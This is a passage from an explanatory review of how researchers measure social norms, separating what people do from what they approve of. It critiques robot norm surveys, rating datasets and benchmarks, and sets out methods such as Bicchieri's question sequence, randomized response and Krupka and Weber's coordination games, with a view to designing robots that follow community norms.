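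Malle and colleagues checked two other explanations of their 2021 results. One was that people had simply listed what they would like to do in each place. When the researchers asked that instead, the answers overlapped with the prescriptions but were clearly different. The other was that people had typed whatever the picture brought to mind, such as "menu" and "food" for a restaurant, whether or not they had a norm in mind. When the researchers asked what came to mind, only one of the top ten prescriptions for the restaurant had a counterpart among the top ten associations.

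These two control questions make it unlikely that the lists record desires or associations, but the researchers report no control question about what people usually do in these places. A restaurant would probably not be a good test, because ordering, eating and paying would come near the top of a list of what people usually do and a list of what they should do. A jogging path might be better. If people are supposed to keep to one side but commonly run two abreast, answers about usual behavior would differ from answers about duty, and the researchers could have seen which the "supposed to" answers resembled.

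Even without that control, the answers are hard to explain as reports of practice alone, because people also listed what they were not allowed to do, which they can't easily have learned just by observing others. However, in 1983 Tversky and Hemenway asked people to list activities "appropriate" to various scenes, and took the answers as evidence of how people sort scenes into categories. Malle and colleagues think those answers reveal norms as well. They may be right, but a list that can be read both ways probably contains some knowledge of what people usually do in a place. The 2021 answers are probably mostly injunctive, with some ordinary activities mixed in.

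It is less clear whether people were reporting what others expect or what they themselves think is right. A diner who thinks it silly to return trays can still truthfully say she is supposed to, because she knows that others expect it. Her answer reflects a normative expectation. Another diner may give the same answer because she thinks returning trays is right, which is a personal normative belief. "Supposed to" seems to refer to other people's demands and "should" to one's own view, but the choice of word made little difference in the 2020 paper. For actions that belonged to the scene, 93% of answers to "supposed to" and 92% of answers to "should" were yes. For places like libraries and restaurants, the two kinds of belief may simply agree, or people may not have heard a difference between the words. The survey can't show which, and the difference would matter for a rule that people privately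 dislike.

Hardly anyone in the sample is likely to have been a farm worker, so the answers about the vegetable harvest mostly show what outsiders think is expected of farm workers. The "community" in community agreement is a sample of Mechanical Turk workers whose average age was 35 and 82% of whom were white.

### Stating a norm and following it

Nobody in these studies watched people in a library or asked them how they behave there. The surveys therefore don't measure what people do, although some papers that draw on them present such a measure.

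In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz use their early survey work to illustrate prevalence, by which they mean that most members of a community comply with a norm. They report prevalence rates between 94% and 21% for the eight prescriptions or prohibitions that people most often stated for everyday scenes. But these percentages are the shares of respondents who stated each norm, and the researchers call them "agreement rates" in the next sentence.

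If the figures were compliance rates, the norm at the bottom of the list would fail the researchers' own test, since a rule that 21% of people follow is not one that most people follow. This problem doesn't arise if 21% is the share of respondents who thought of the norm. For example, only 21% of respondents might type "push in your chair" for the boardroom because few think it worth mentioning, even if nearly everyone does it. Similarly, 94% might type "be quiet" for the library even if a third of the visitors are chatting.

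Malle and colleagues give an extreme example in their 2021 paper when explaining why people find prohibitions harder to list. Some beaches allow nudity, so the others need an explicit rule against it, but no beach allows murder, so none needs to state that it is prohibited. Almost everyone at a beach obeys the prohibition on murder, but almost nobody would type it when shown a picture of a beach.

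The share of people who mention a norm can also change with how researchers run the survey, even if waiters behave the same way. People can type more in a minute than in thirty seconds. If the coders had merged "serve customers" and "deliver food", the combined norm would have scored higher than either does alone.

The share of people who mention a norm can be an unreliable measure of how many comply with it. People probably think first of the rules they see others keep, but they may also mention a norm because others keep breaking it. Participants in the 2021 study tended to type the more widely mentioned norms earlier, which is some evidence that mentions reflect how widely shared a norm is, but the correlation was weak (−0.26). A survey of mentions would also miss a decline in compliance if people still demanded that others follow the norm.

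The mistake would matter if a designer copied the survey figures into a robot. Malle, Bello and Scheutz want the designer's starting set of norms to include an estimate of how many people obey each one, and the survey figures would give the robot an estimate that only one person in five obeys the eighth norm on the list.

The 2021 paper avoids this slip by calling the share of mentions "agreement". But its definition of a norm also requires that enough people follow the instruction, which it didn't test, so strictly speaking the paper collected candidate norms.

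### From answers to a robot's rules

The 2020 paper describes how to get from such a survey to a working robot, using a robot nursing assistant as its example. Researchers would first survey the community where the robot will work, to build what the paper calls a Starting Norm Base. They would then put these norms into a program that plans the robot's actions, and let people correct the program before any robot enters a ward. The paper reports survey results from 80 people who listed norms and 100 who answered yes or no. These results overlap so much with those of the 2021 paper that the two papers probably share data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In both, for example, 87.5% of the common prescriptions were unique to one scene.

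Malle and colleagues write a norm as a tuple

N = ⟨S, C, A, D^f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context, A the action, D the type of norm (prescription or prohibition), f the force with which people demand it, and P its prevalence, which they define as the extent to which the community actually obeys it. Later in the paper, however, they write that the proportion of people who judge a norm applicable to a context "indexes prevalence". That would make P the share of yes answers. Respondents also said yes to about half of the prescriptions borrowed from other places, so on this reading about half of the people in a boardroom would be doing things that belong in a cave or on a beach.

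The error does less harm than it might because the design that follows does not use P. The researchers picture the Starting Norm Base as a cube whose three dimensions are contexts, actions, and the type and force of the norm. A cell might hold the instruction to be quiet in a patient's room, but it cannot record how many of the staff keep quiet there. When planning, the robot looks for actions that satisfy as many norms as possible and violate the less forceful ones first. It therefore chooses its actions using injunctive norms alone. These are suitable for deciding what the robot must not do, but they give it little help in predicting what a nurse or a visitor will do next.

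The survey doesn't measure the force f either. A list of things people are supposed to do can't show that washing one's hands matters more than greeting a colleague. To measure force, the researchers suggest that future surveys use terms for different degrees of demand in their questions. One could then ask what is "required" in a patient's room and what is only "suggested".

People would correct the robot's norms in what the researchers call a Norm Learning Game. The system receives a task, such as taking medication to a patient, and proposes a sequence of actions. A human teacher from the community then judges whether the proposed actions are appropriate. She can point out that the system has mistaken the context, add a missing norm or change the force of one. These corrections all concern what the robot ought to do, so it would not learn that most nurses on the ward skip one of the steps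 unless a teacher happened to mention it. As of 2020, the researchers had not tested the full method.

They also recommend consulting training materials and hospital manuals, and interviewing people with a stake in the ward. A manual records what an institution officially requires, which staff may not follow or approve of, so norms taken from manuals need their own label in the norm base. Manuals also describe human roles, like the picture survey, which asked about people in jobs such as waiting tables. Patients would not always want a machine that assists a nurse to do what the nurse is supposed to do.

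Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle had earlier used the same kind of survey for a learning algorithm in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*. They describe the algorithm's task as learning what is permitted "from observation", and give the example of a newcomer who watches people in a library. However, they tested it on survey respondents' yes or no answers about whether actions were permitted, which are reports of permission rather than observations of behavior.

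### One person's answers

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) implemented norm learning on a physical robot. They drove Pepper, a child-sized humanoid, to ten places at Penn State University: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. At each place Pepper filmed its surroundings, predicted what kind of room it was in and then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about its six possible actions, which were talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking.

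The system can also represent obligations and prohibitions, but all the questions were about permission. Pepper could therefore learn from the answers that it may be quiet in a library, but not that it must be. In a cafeteria, such answers would not distinguish queuing from taking milk, since both are permitted.

The experimenter, rather than a community, typed in the answers to Pepper's questions, basing them on earlier studies of norms by Sarathy, Scheutz, Malle and others. Pepper asked at most thirty questions, and it learned one person's reading of other people's survey results. Ayub and Wagner say that their method assumes correct answers from the human. They aimed to show that a robot could learn about rooms and norms as it went along. The experiment is reasonable evidence of that, but it provides no new evidence about what anyone approves of.

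Some of the answers are puzzling. Pepper learned that being quiet was permitted in only one of the two classrooms and one of the two offices, or at least that the evidence was mixed, yet an office is unlikely to forbid silence. The experimenter may have been thinking of a teacher, who has to talk, or of what people in offices normally do, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't record the reason. For talking quietly, the answer was no at one library and yes at the other. Pepper recorded this as uncertainty about libraries in general, but the two libraries could equally have had different rules.

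### Ratings of what is appropriate

In many of the larger datasets, people rate how "appropriate" an action is. For *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022) generated images of a simulated living room containing a robot and varying numbers of people, children and pets. For each image, 15 English-speaking crowd workers rated actions such as vacuuming, carrying drinks and starting a conversation from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"). They were rating the actions of a robot rather than those of a person in a similar job.

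The ratings are best read as a measure of approval in a broad sense. They can't be reports of what robots commonly do, because few people have ever seen a robot mop the floor around a group of guests. They could reflect what people do, since hosts don't usually vacuum during a party, but most hosts would also think it rude. Approval in this broad sense also includes things that aren't norms. In the 2020 preprint of *Mind Your Manners!* by Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, vacuuming and carrying large objects were rated less appropriate when the robot was very close to people. A rater might have given a low score because the action is bad manners, because a robot carrying a table might hit someone, or because she dislikes the noise.

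A rating scale of this kind also doesn't measure obligation. A rater who gives carrying drinks a 5 would welcome it, but she may not think the robot does wrong if it brings none. A low score may mean that she finds an action merely awkward or that she thinks it should never happen. If a designer treats high scores as requirements, the robot will treat every welcome action as a duty.

The raters also did not know the household in the picture or its rules. This may be harmless when they judge whether a robot should push a vacuum cleaner into a circle of guests, but it matters more when they judge whether the robot may carry food into the living room, because families differ on that.

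According to *GRACE* (2024), the enlarged version of the data, MannersDB+, has scores from 9,238 people for three kinds of robot, each shown in 1,000 scenes, though only a few people judged each scene. *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) combines the living-room scenes with a matching set of offices and hallways, with about three ratings per image, and trains a model to predict the average rating as the correct answer. Three raters who all choose 3 have the same average as one who chooses 1 and two who choose 4, so the model can't learn that someone in the second group objected strongly.

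Whether to average ratings depends on what they express. *StARS* (2026) applies a recommender system, which online shops use to predict a customer's taste, to ratings from MannersDB+ and from a dataset about robots moving around people. This makes sense if each rating expresses the rater's own taste. If each rater is reporting a norm that her community shares, the differences between raters are mostly error, and averaging is better. Nobody asked the raters which they meant, so one team can treat the scores as personal preferences and another can treat the same scores as social norms.

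Studies of human behavior have the same difficulty. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) uses ratings from 555 Americans, who scored everyday behaviors in common situations from 0 ("extremely inappropriate") to 9 ("extremely appropriate"). Each of the 555 combinations of behavior and situation received about 40 ratings, so the averages are much steadier than those from three raters. But more raters only give a more precise estimate of how appropriate people find a behavior on average. The ratings don't show how many people do it, or whether a rater with unusual views gave her own opinion or what she thought was everyone else's.

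### What the robot should do

Li, Milani and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, came closer to capturing a single kind of belief. They described situations in which a household robot has to choose between norms, and asked people how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with statements that began "The robot should". In one situation, the robot overhears that a dinner guest may be allergic to the food. It could interrupt the conversation, quietly tell its owner or do nothing. They collected 301 valid responses from the United States and 435 from China.

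The answers are personal normative beliefs, because respondents gave their own opinion of what the robot ought to do. They also answered as the robot's owner. In a scenario where a fire or burst pipe threatens the respondent in the bathroom, Americans agreed more than Chinese respondents that the robot should come straight in (5.35 against 4.56), while Chinese respondents agreed more that it should knock (4.79 against 4.32). Respondents who imagined being in that bathroom may have been stating what they wanted for themselves, which they could waive, rather than a rule they would apply to their neighbors' robots.

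Li and colleagues suggest that the two groups may find the same act intrusive to different degrees, or may disagree about whether a robot has to follow rules such as knocking. Neither explanation concerns how people behave in the two countries. The groups also differed in average age (41 and 31) and in the proportion of men and women, so the gap may not be entirely cultural.

The wording caused another problem in a situation where the robot meets someone walking on the wrong side of a hallway. Two of the three statements had the robot move left, one for the person's safety and the other to accommodate the person, so respondents were rating a reason together with an action. A designer who wants to know whether the robot should move aside would have to ask that separately.

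### Benchmarks with a correct answer

Some newer datasets use questions with one correct answer instead of ratings on a scale. For *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) took short videos filmed from the wearer's point of view and asked which of five actions the wearer should take next. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the wearer has to weigh her own safety against helping. Rezaei and colleagues define norms as shared expectations, but a language model wrote the candidate answers. Two people checked each item and could replace the answer, and the researchers settled any disagreements. The 1,853 questions therefore record what a very small number of people thought most appropriate, in a set selected to favor clear cases. People scored 92% on the finished benchmark and the best model 54%. The human score shows that other people tend to agree with the answers, but not how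 divided people are about harder cases, because the researchers built the benchmark to have high agreement.

For *NoRA* (2026), annotators worked through similar scenes more slowly. They first wrote down five to ten facts that bore on what to do, which the instructions told them to keep descriptive. Then they linked the facts to reasons and sorted the reasons into ones the person must, should or may consider. This separates observations from judgments, but the "descriptive" facts are about the scene, for example that somebody's hands are full. They are not descriptive norms, which are about how people usually act in such scenes. Only at the end did the annotators look at what the wearer went on to do and review the original *EgoNormia* answer. This adds actual behavior, but only that of one person on one occasion.

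Other benchmarks start from a norm and test whether agents or people apply it. *NormAct* (2026) gives a simulated agent an everyday errand and leaves a relevant norm out of the instructions, such as waiting in a queue, turning off a faucet or giving priority to an elder. A high score means that the agent followed the norm. For *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), people read about a robot that sees several objects and receives a request such as "hand me the spatula", then decided which object the speaker meant. The researchers built further examples only from scenes in which the object that fitted their norm got the most votes or tied for the most. Agreement varied considerably between norms. Such votes show that people use a norm to interpret a request, which is some evidence that they know it, but not how many people follow it or would object if the robot didn't.

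Datasets that record what people actually do mainly cover movement. Tjomsland and colleagues mention one recorded by a camera above a large hall at the University of Edinburgh, which shows how people walk past and across one another. They note that researchers can use these paths as targets for a robot's navigation. A robot trained that way would learn where people usually walk, including any shortcuts that others in the hall find rude.

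## Asking about practice and approval separately

A designer who wants to measure both kinds of norm could ask what people usually do as well as what they approve of. That would help, but respondents often let one affect their answers about the other.

### Why answers mix the two

Bear and Knobe (2016), in *Normality*, found this kind of mixture in people's use of the word "normal". They asked 92 people on Mechanical Turk about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Each participant gave only one kind of answer for all 20, either the average amount, the ideal amount or a normal amount. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for a normal amount. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 70% of the quantities, about twice as often as expected by chance. Both averages and ideals helped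 to predict what people called normal, with averages weighted about twice as heavily.

The mixture of practice and approval in what people called normal varied by topic. Participants guessed that 35% of students cheat on an exam, while those who gave a normal figure put it at 16%. For a doctor running late, participants put both the average and the normal delay at about 18 minutes, although the ideal was 4. A designer who has asked what is normal in a cafeteria can't separate practice from approval afterwards, because nobody knows how much of each went into an answer.

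Asking about the average seems to avoid the problem. Bear and Knobe showed 302 people pictures of 100 "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, for a second each. Every stagnar had a grade for how well it worked, and the researchers varied both the average length and the best length. Some participants then adjusted a slider to show a normal stagnar, and their answers moved towards both the average and the best length. Others adjusted it to show an average stagnar, and their answers followed the true average without moving towards the best length. People could evidently separate the average from the best when asked for the average, although they had no reason to lie about the length of a tool, as they may have when asked about social behaviour.

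Children sometimes infer what a group's members should do from what the group does. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So it is, so it shall be*, told children aged 4 to 13 and adults about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways such as what they ate. Participants then judged individuals who didn't fit, such as a Hibble who ate what Glerks eat. The researchers never said what Hibbles were supposed to do, but children tended to think the nonconformist was doing something wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, this tendency declined with age, and adults did not share it. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* later repeated the test in mainland China and found the tendency there too, with some variation. A household robot that learns from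 whoever is in the room should therefore be careful with a young child's rules, because a five-year-old who says that nobody is allowed to sit in a certain chair may only have noticed that nobody does.

Adults may also take common behavior to be right. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites a survey in 30 European countries in which people who thought a questionable behavior was common, such as casual sex or paying cash to avoid taxes, tended to find it more justifiable. But this correlation could also arise because people who approve of a behavior assume that many others do it.

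The adults who saw nothing wrong with an unusual Hibble may have thought that food is a matter of taste. Tworek and Cimpian argue, from five studies with 629 children and adults, that people tend to explain a custom by something inherent in it, and that this leads them to conclude that the custom is good. Someone who thinks that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, for example, will easily conclude that giving roses is good. If this is right, designers should be most careful with customs that seem to have an obvious reason. For instance, diners who pile their coats on the next chair because it is convenient may soon come to think that the chair is meant for coats.

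### Words that can mean either

"Expected" is a particularly risky word for a survey, because it is both a strong word for a duty and an ordinary word for a forecast. Malle (2020), in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, measured how strong people think it is, along with dozens of similar words. He wanted to know whether English speakers agree that some words for prescriptions and prohibitions are stronger than others, and he ran four studies on Mechanical Turk:

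1. 120 people ranked 23 words, either for prescriptions or for prohibitions, from the strongest to those that express no demand at all.
2. About 400 people rated roughly half as many words each from 1 to 10. Malle divided the words into two sets to see whether a word's neighbors affected its rating, and they hardly did. The average ratings almost perfectly matched the earlier rankings (a correlation of 0.98).
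3. 202 people imagined joining a new community and rated, from 1 to 11, how strongly it wants its members to do or avoid something when somebody there uses a given word.
4. 201 people ranked eight words and then rated the same eight. Malle kept the words whose average positions were clearly distinct in both tasks, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap.

The result was a scale with five levels on each side:

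| Prescription | Strength (1–11) | Prohibition | Strength (1–11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

Words for permission, such as "permitted" and "tolerated", lie between the two sides of the scale. The scale records how strongly people should do something, whereas the earlier robot surveys recorded only that they should.

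"Expected" is the second-strongest prescription on the scale, but Malle had told participants to judge how much a community wants its members to do something, so they had little reason to read the word as a prediction. Someone who answers yes to "Are diners expected to leave by two?" has had no such instruction and may only mean that most of them will be gone by then. The scale measures how strong the word is when people take it as a demand, but not how often they take it that way, so "called for" is a safer choice in a robot survey.

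Malle acknowledges other gaps. He doesn't know whether the steps between words are equal, or whether an "unacceptable" act is always worse than an "objectionable" one. The words are also in English, so a team working in another language would have to build its own scale.

Many robot datasets use the word "appropriate", which ranked low among the prescriptions in Malle's first two studies, not far above words like "optional". In the third study, "inappropriate" was a prohibition of medium strength. The low rank of "appropriate" is another reason not to treat a high rating of a robot's action as a duty to perform it.

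"Supposed to" has a different weakness, because it leaves out whose view is at issue. It can also report a rumor, as in "The soup is supposed to be good". Survey writers can avoid the problems with all these words by stating who did something or who holds an opinion.

| Risky wording | Could be about practice | Could be about approval | Clearer question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it normal to leave your tray? | Most diners do | It is acceptable | How many of the last 100 diners left theirs? |
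| Are people expected to return trays? | They probably will | They have to | Do you think most of your colleagues would say that diners should return them? |
| Is it appropriate to eat at your desk? | It is usual here | It is allowed, or even good | Do you yourself think it is wrong to eat at one's desk? |
| What are you supposed to do here? | What one comes here for | What others demand | What would other people here object to if you didn't do it? |

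### One's own view and other people's

Questions about approval also need to distinguish a respondent's own opinion from what she believes other people think. *Measuring Social Norms in Economics* (Görges and Nosenzo, 2020) illustrates this with a study by Bursztyn and colleagues in Saudi Arabia, where women typically needed a male guardian's permission to work outside the home. Nearly 90% of the young husbands in the study thought such work was appropriate for women, but a large majority underestimated how many other young men agreed. This is pluralistic ignorance, the same mistake Bicchieri's veiled women made about one another.

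As with the veil, either answer alone would have been misleading, but together they helped explain why so few women had jobs and suggested a remedy. When Bursztyn and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of the husbands how many others approved, those husbands became more willing to help their wives look for work. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

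These mistaken beliefs can also disappear quickly. Görges and Nosenzo cite research by Galbiati and colleagues in Britain in 2020. Before the lockdown became law, most people approved of keeping their distance and not shaking hands, but thought that most others didn't. After the law passed, their beliefs about others soon caught up with what others actually thought, while their own views stayed the same. A robot taught in early March that Britons disapproved of refusing a handshake would have been wrong about their own opinions and, within weeks, also wrong about what they believed others thought.

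A survey item can also seem to measure approval when it doesn't. Many international surveys ask whether people agree that a pre-school child suffers when the mother is working. Görges and Nosenzo warn against using the answers as a measure of norms, since respondents may agree only because there are no good nurseries nearby. Similarly, "Vacuuming during dinner disturbs people" is a poor item for a robot survey, because someone may agree with it and still think vacuuming during dinner is acceptable in her own house.

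### Bicchieri's sequence of questions

Bicchieri's training slides, *Measuring Social Norms*, give the fullest procedure for measuring these quantities separately. Her running example is open defecation, which public health programs try to reduce, but the same steps apply to trays.

1. Measure behavior. Researchers watch people or ask them what they do.
2. Measure empirical expectations. Researchers ask what people believe about the behavior they have just measured. The simplest version is whether most others do it, a harder one is whether more or fewer than 70% do, and the hardest is what proportion do.
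3. Measure personal normative beliefs. Researchers ask whether people themselves think one should do it.
4. Measure normative expectations. Researchers ask how most others answered the question in step 3, and what would happen to someone whom the community caught breaking the rule.
5. Measure conditional preferences. Researchers describe situations in which other people's conduct and opinions are different, and ask what the respondent would do.

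The order matters because step 2 builds on step 1 and step 4 on step 3. Once researchers know how many people do something, they can reward those who guess the number correctly. Bicchieri says the aim is to make people think about what others do, since they often have only a vague idea of it, rather than to find out who guesses well.

Every step can fail. Watching people is accurate but may be difficult, and people may behave differently if they notice. Asking them is cheap, but they may be embarrassed to tell the truth. Bicchieri suggests a device with a die to protect them. Each respondent secretly picks a number from 1 to 6 and rolls the die. If her number comes up, she says that she does the thing in question whether she does or not, and otherwise she tells the truth. Nobody can tell why a particular person said yes, but the researchers can still work out how common the behavior is. If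 *p* is the share of people who really do it and *y* the share who say yes, then

*y* = 1/6 + (5/6)*p*, so *p* = (6*y* − 1)/5

If 40% of diners say they leave their trays on the table, the true figure is about 28%. Protecting privacy this way requires a larger sample, in this example about 70% more respondents than truthful direct answers would need for the same precision. The die protects only people who say yes, because anyone who says no must be telling the truth or cheating. The forced answer therefore has to be the embarrassing one, so the question should be "Do you leave your tray?" rather than "Do you take it back?"

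Researchers can use the same device for personal normative beliefs, where they can't reward accurate answers because they can't check them. Bicchieri also advises asking about the same belief in several wordings and averaging the answers, so that no single phrase has too much influence. This reduces noise but won't remove a bias that all the wordings share. If every question uses the word "normal", for example, the average will still mix practice with approval.

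The last step is the hardest, since people have to imagine a community unlike their own. Bicchieri offers two ways of doing it. Researchers can ask directly what the respondent would do if 90% of her community behaved in some way and only 10% thought it right. Or they can tell a short story about someone else, which people with little education find easier. For trays, the story might concern a man called Sam who has always taken his tray back. It would come in four versions:

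| | 10% say that diners should return trays | 90% say that they should |
|---|---|---|
| **10% return their trays** | Will Sam keep returning his? | Will Sam keep returning his? |
| **90% return their trays** | Will Sam keep returning his? | Will Sam keep returning his? |

The pattern of answers shows what respondents think Sam's preference depends on. If they think he will return his tray in all four cases, they see it as his habit or a matter of conscience. If they think only the number of people returning trays matters to him, they see a descriptive norm in Bicchieri's narrow sense. If they think he will probably continue only when both figures are high, they are describing a social norm as she defines it. No other step can establish this because, as Bicchieri notes, people may agree that most others think open defecation wrong and still be describing a moral or prudential rule that everyone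 happens to share.

A story makes the task easier, but respondents then describe how they think Sam would behave, which may not be how they would behave themselves. A direct question avoids that problem, but people aren't always good at predicting their own behavior. Neither version can replace observing what happens when practice in a real cafeteria changes.

Bicchieri also asks people whom they trust and whom they respect, then repeats the hypothetical questions with "90% of them" in place of "90% of your community". In a cafeteria, this could show whether a diner cares more about the colleagues at her table or about her supervisor.

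### Paying people to guess what others said

Steps 3 and 4 of the sequence can stand alone as a shorter method. Bicchieri and Xiao introduced it in 2009, in the same paper that tested what people do when practice and approval conflict. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Experimental methods*, as part of a review of ways to measure injunctive norms. Participants read about the dictator game and answered yes or no to whether the dictator should split the money roughly equally. They then guessed how many participants had said yes, and the researchers paid those who guessed correctly.

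The first answer is a personal normative belief and the second a normative expectation, so researchers can detect pluralistic ignorance without further questions. Görges and Nosenzo describe a version in which one group guesses another group's answers. Using the same group for both steps may make it easier for people to see that the second question is about others' opinions, since they have just given their own.

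The method is harder to run than an ordinary questionnaire because researchers have to collect the first answers before they can pay for the second, and respondents have to understand how the payment works. A yes-or-no format also doesn't record degrees of approval, although Lane and colleagues have since used four categories.

Respondents can also make a norm appear where none exists. If researchers ask diners whether one should take coffee with milk or black, and offer no other answer, most people will pick the one they like and guess others picked it too. The results may then look like a shared rule about milk. Charness and colleagues call this a false positive and list it as a weakness of the method when every available action is acceptable. A robot survey should therefore always include "it doesn't matter" among the answers.

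Charness and colleagues note that researchers have asked what is "fair", what people "should" do and what is "appropriate", and that these wordings may bring different norms to mind. For example, some people think it is fair for everyone to contribute the same amount, while others think richer people should contribute more. A question about fairness may draw respondents' attention to one of these rules even if they know both.

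The most serious worry is that researchers do not pay respondents for honest answers in the first step. Görges and Nosenzo imagine a survey on premarital sex in a society that disapproves of contraception. Respondents say that using it is very appropriate because that seems the respectable answer to give a researcher. In the second step, they realise that others will have done the same, so they guess that most people said it was appropriate. The two sets of answers then agree, but they wrongly suggest that the society approves of contraception.

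Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022), in *Measuring Norms*, tested whether this happens. In a variant of the dictator game, they varied the threat that outside monitors would punish participants, which gave some a reason to misstate their beliefs about what was right. The effect on the reported norms was relatively small and not statistically significant. The researchers had registered their plan beforehand, so they couldn't have picked this result from several analyses. But a result that isn't significant can't rule out a modest bias, and a question about dividing money is less sensitive than one about sex or hygiene.

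A further exploratory analysis suggested that participants' awareness of the reasons to misreport is important. According to Charness and colleagues, Aycinena and colleagues conclude that the bias is a potential threat when people know that they have a reason to lie in the first step and realise in the second that others had the same reason. Diners probably won't lie much about trays. The cleaners might lie if the office manager collected the questionnaires and one question was whether they should eat at separate tables. They would also know that the other cleaners were in the same position. For such questions, researchers should use anonymous answers or the die, and someone other than the manager should collect the questionnaires.

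### Rewarding people for agreeing

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found a way to reward people's answers about approval without asking for their own opinions. Their 199 participants read about someone dividing money and rated each of her possible choices as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The researchers then drew one choice at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to everyone who had given it the most common rating in the session.

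Participants therefore had to guess what others would say, knowing that the others were trying to do the same. This is a coordination game, like two people who have lost each other in a city and have to guess where to meet. There are many ways to match, and the payments don't favor any of them. Krupka and Weber argue that people will settle on the answer they all recognise as socially correct, just as the lost pair might go to the main station.

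They tested the method with two versions of a game that had the same possible outcomes. In one, the person deciding started with $10 and could give some of it to another player. In the other, both players started with $5, and the person deciding could give money or take it. An equal split was rated the most appropriate choice in both versions, but ratings of the alternatives differed. Leaving the other player with $2 was most often rated "somewhat inappropriate" if it meant giving $2, but "very inappropriate" if it meant taking $3. Görges and Nosenzo point out that researchers who had asked only for the best choice would have missed this difference.

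A robot that clears tables can take a plate too early or too late, and diners may agree on the right moment but mind one mistake much more than the other. A designer who asks only about the ideal behavior won't learn which way the robot should err. Asking diners to rate each alternative, including doing nothing, would show this, and it is also the easiest way to tell whether they require a behavior or only permit it. If diners approve of both taking milk and drinking coffee black, there is no rule about milk, however highly they rate taking it.

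Krupka and Weber use the ratings in a simple formula for what people do:

*u*(*a*) = *V*(π(*a*)) + γ*N*(*a*)

Here *u*(*a*) is how much a person wants to take action *a*. It depends on the value *V* she puts on the money π(*a*) that the action brings her and on the action's appropriateness *N*(*a*), which runs from −1 to 1. γ is how much she cares about acting appropriately. Someone with a γ of zero takes the money whatever others think. Krupka and Weber estimated that people would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate rather than inappropriate, at least in these games. Separating *N* from γ is useful for robot designers. Diners in two cafeterias may agree that leaving a tray is wrong, yet more of them may leave one in the cafeteria where people care less or are in more of a hurry.

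It is not entirely clear what the ratings measure. They are meant to capture normative expectations, but Görges and Nosenzo point out that a participant who thinks others will guess at the norm is forming a belief about what those others believe other people believe. In practice, people probably don't reason that far. The method also doesn't measure private opinions, so researchers would have to add a question about them to detect pluralistic ignorance.

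People may also match on something other than the norm, for example by all choosing the leftmost answer. Fallucchi and Nosenzo tested this by putting smiley faces of different sizes next to the ratings to make some ratings stand out. The faces made little difference where there was a clear norm, but without one, people tended to choose the rating with the most conspicuous face. Charness and colleagues add that a second study by the same researchers didn't reproduce this distortion, and that other teams found little sign of one. Still, robot designers care about cases without a clear norm. For example, most places have settled rules about queues but hardly any about robots in queues. If people asked about robots have no shared norm to match on, agreement in their answers may reflect the layout of the questionnaire.

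Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating because they feared that people would choose it as an easy way to match each other's answers. Without one, respondents must rate even the choice between milk and no milk as appropriate or inappropriate. Charness and colleagues cite more recent work in which participants seemed to choose a neutral answer because they really were neutral, so a robot survey can probably include one.

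### Choosing a method

The cheapest way to measure normative expectations is to ask people a single question about how they think most others would judge an action, without paying them for accuracy. Görges and Nosenzo recommend paying whenever possible, because unpaid respondents may not bother to think about others and may give their own view instead. They may also answer in a way that justifies their own behavior. For example, someone who never wears a mask on the bus may claim that other passengers don't mind.

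Later evidence weakens the case for paying respondents. Charness and colleagues report several studies in which people gave nearly the same ratings in the coordination game with and without payment. Payment should matter most when honest answers are awkward for the respondent, and Fallucchi and colleagues found in 2025 that it reduced self-serving answers in such cases. Unpaid questions are probably good enough for norms about trays and queues, but payment is worth the trouble for rules that respondents themselves break.

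The two paid methods also seem to agree. Charness and colleagues report that Lane and colleagues got consistent results from the coordination game and from a version of Bicchieri and Xiao's method with four ratings. Another comparison found that both methods identified norms that researchers had established by other means, and that the coordination game's ratings fitted best in a model of how norms affect choices. Most tests of these methods involve dividing money in a laboratory, where people's norms are fairly clear, so they offer only moderate assurance that the methods would work in hospital corridors.

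Neither method works well if a place has more than one norm. Görges and Nosenzo describe a study in rural Kenya by Fromell and colleagues, who asked how appropriate it was to share one's wealth with other villagers. On average, people thought it appropriate to share most of their wealth, but a sizeable minority thought this inappropriate. Supporters of sharing were older and poorer. Reporting only the average would have hidden this disagreement.

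Panizza and colleagues have developed a method for such cases, which Charness and colleagues also review. Participants draw a separate profile of ratings for each norm that they think exists, then guess how many people out of 100 would endorse each. For the dictator game and a similar one, participants drew four to five profiles on average, which is a lot to ask in a short survey. A designer who already knows which groups might disagree, such as cleaners and office staff, can ask each group separately, but the questions have to name the group. In studies that Charness and colleagues cite, people with different political identities answered according to their own side's norms only if the researchers had reminded them which side they were on.

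Dimant measures beliefs about both practice and approval with another method, in which people distribute ten points over the possible actions according to how many others they think took each one, or how many said people should take it. The two sets of answers are directly comparable, and they show how certain people are, since someone with little idea spreads the points evenly. Charness and colleagues think the method works better for beliefs about behavior, which researchers can check against what people did, than for injunctive norms. Because the points only compare actions with one another, they can't show that people disapprove of all of them.

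### Questions for a robot that clears tables
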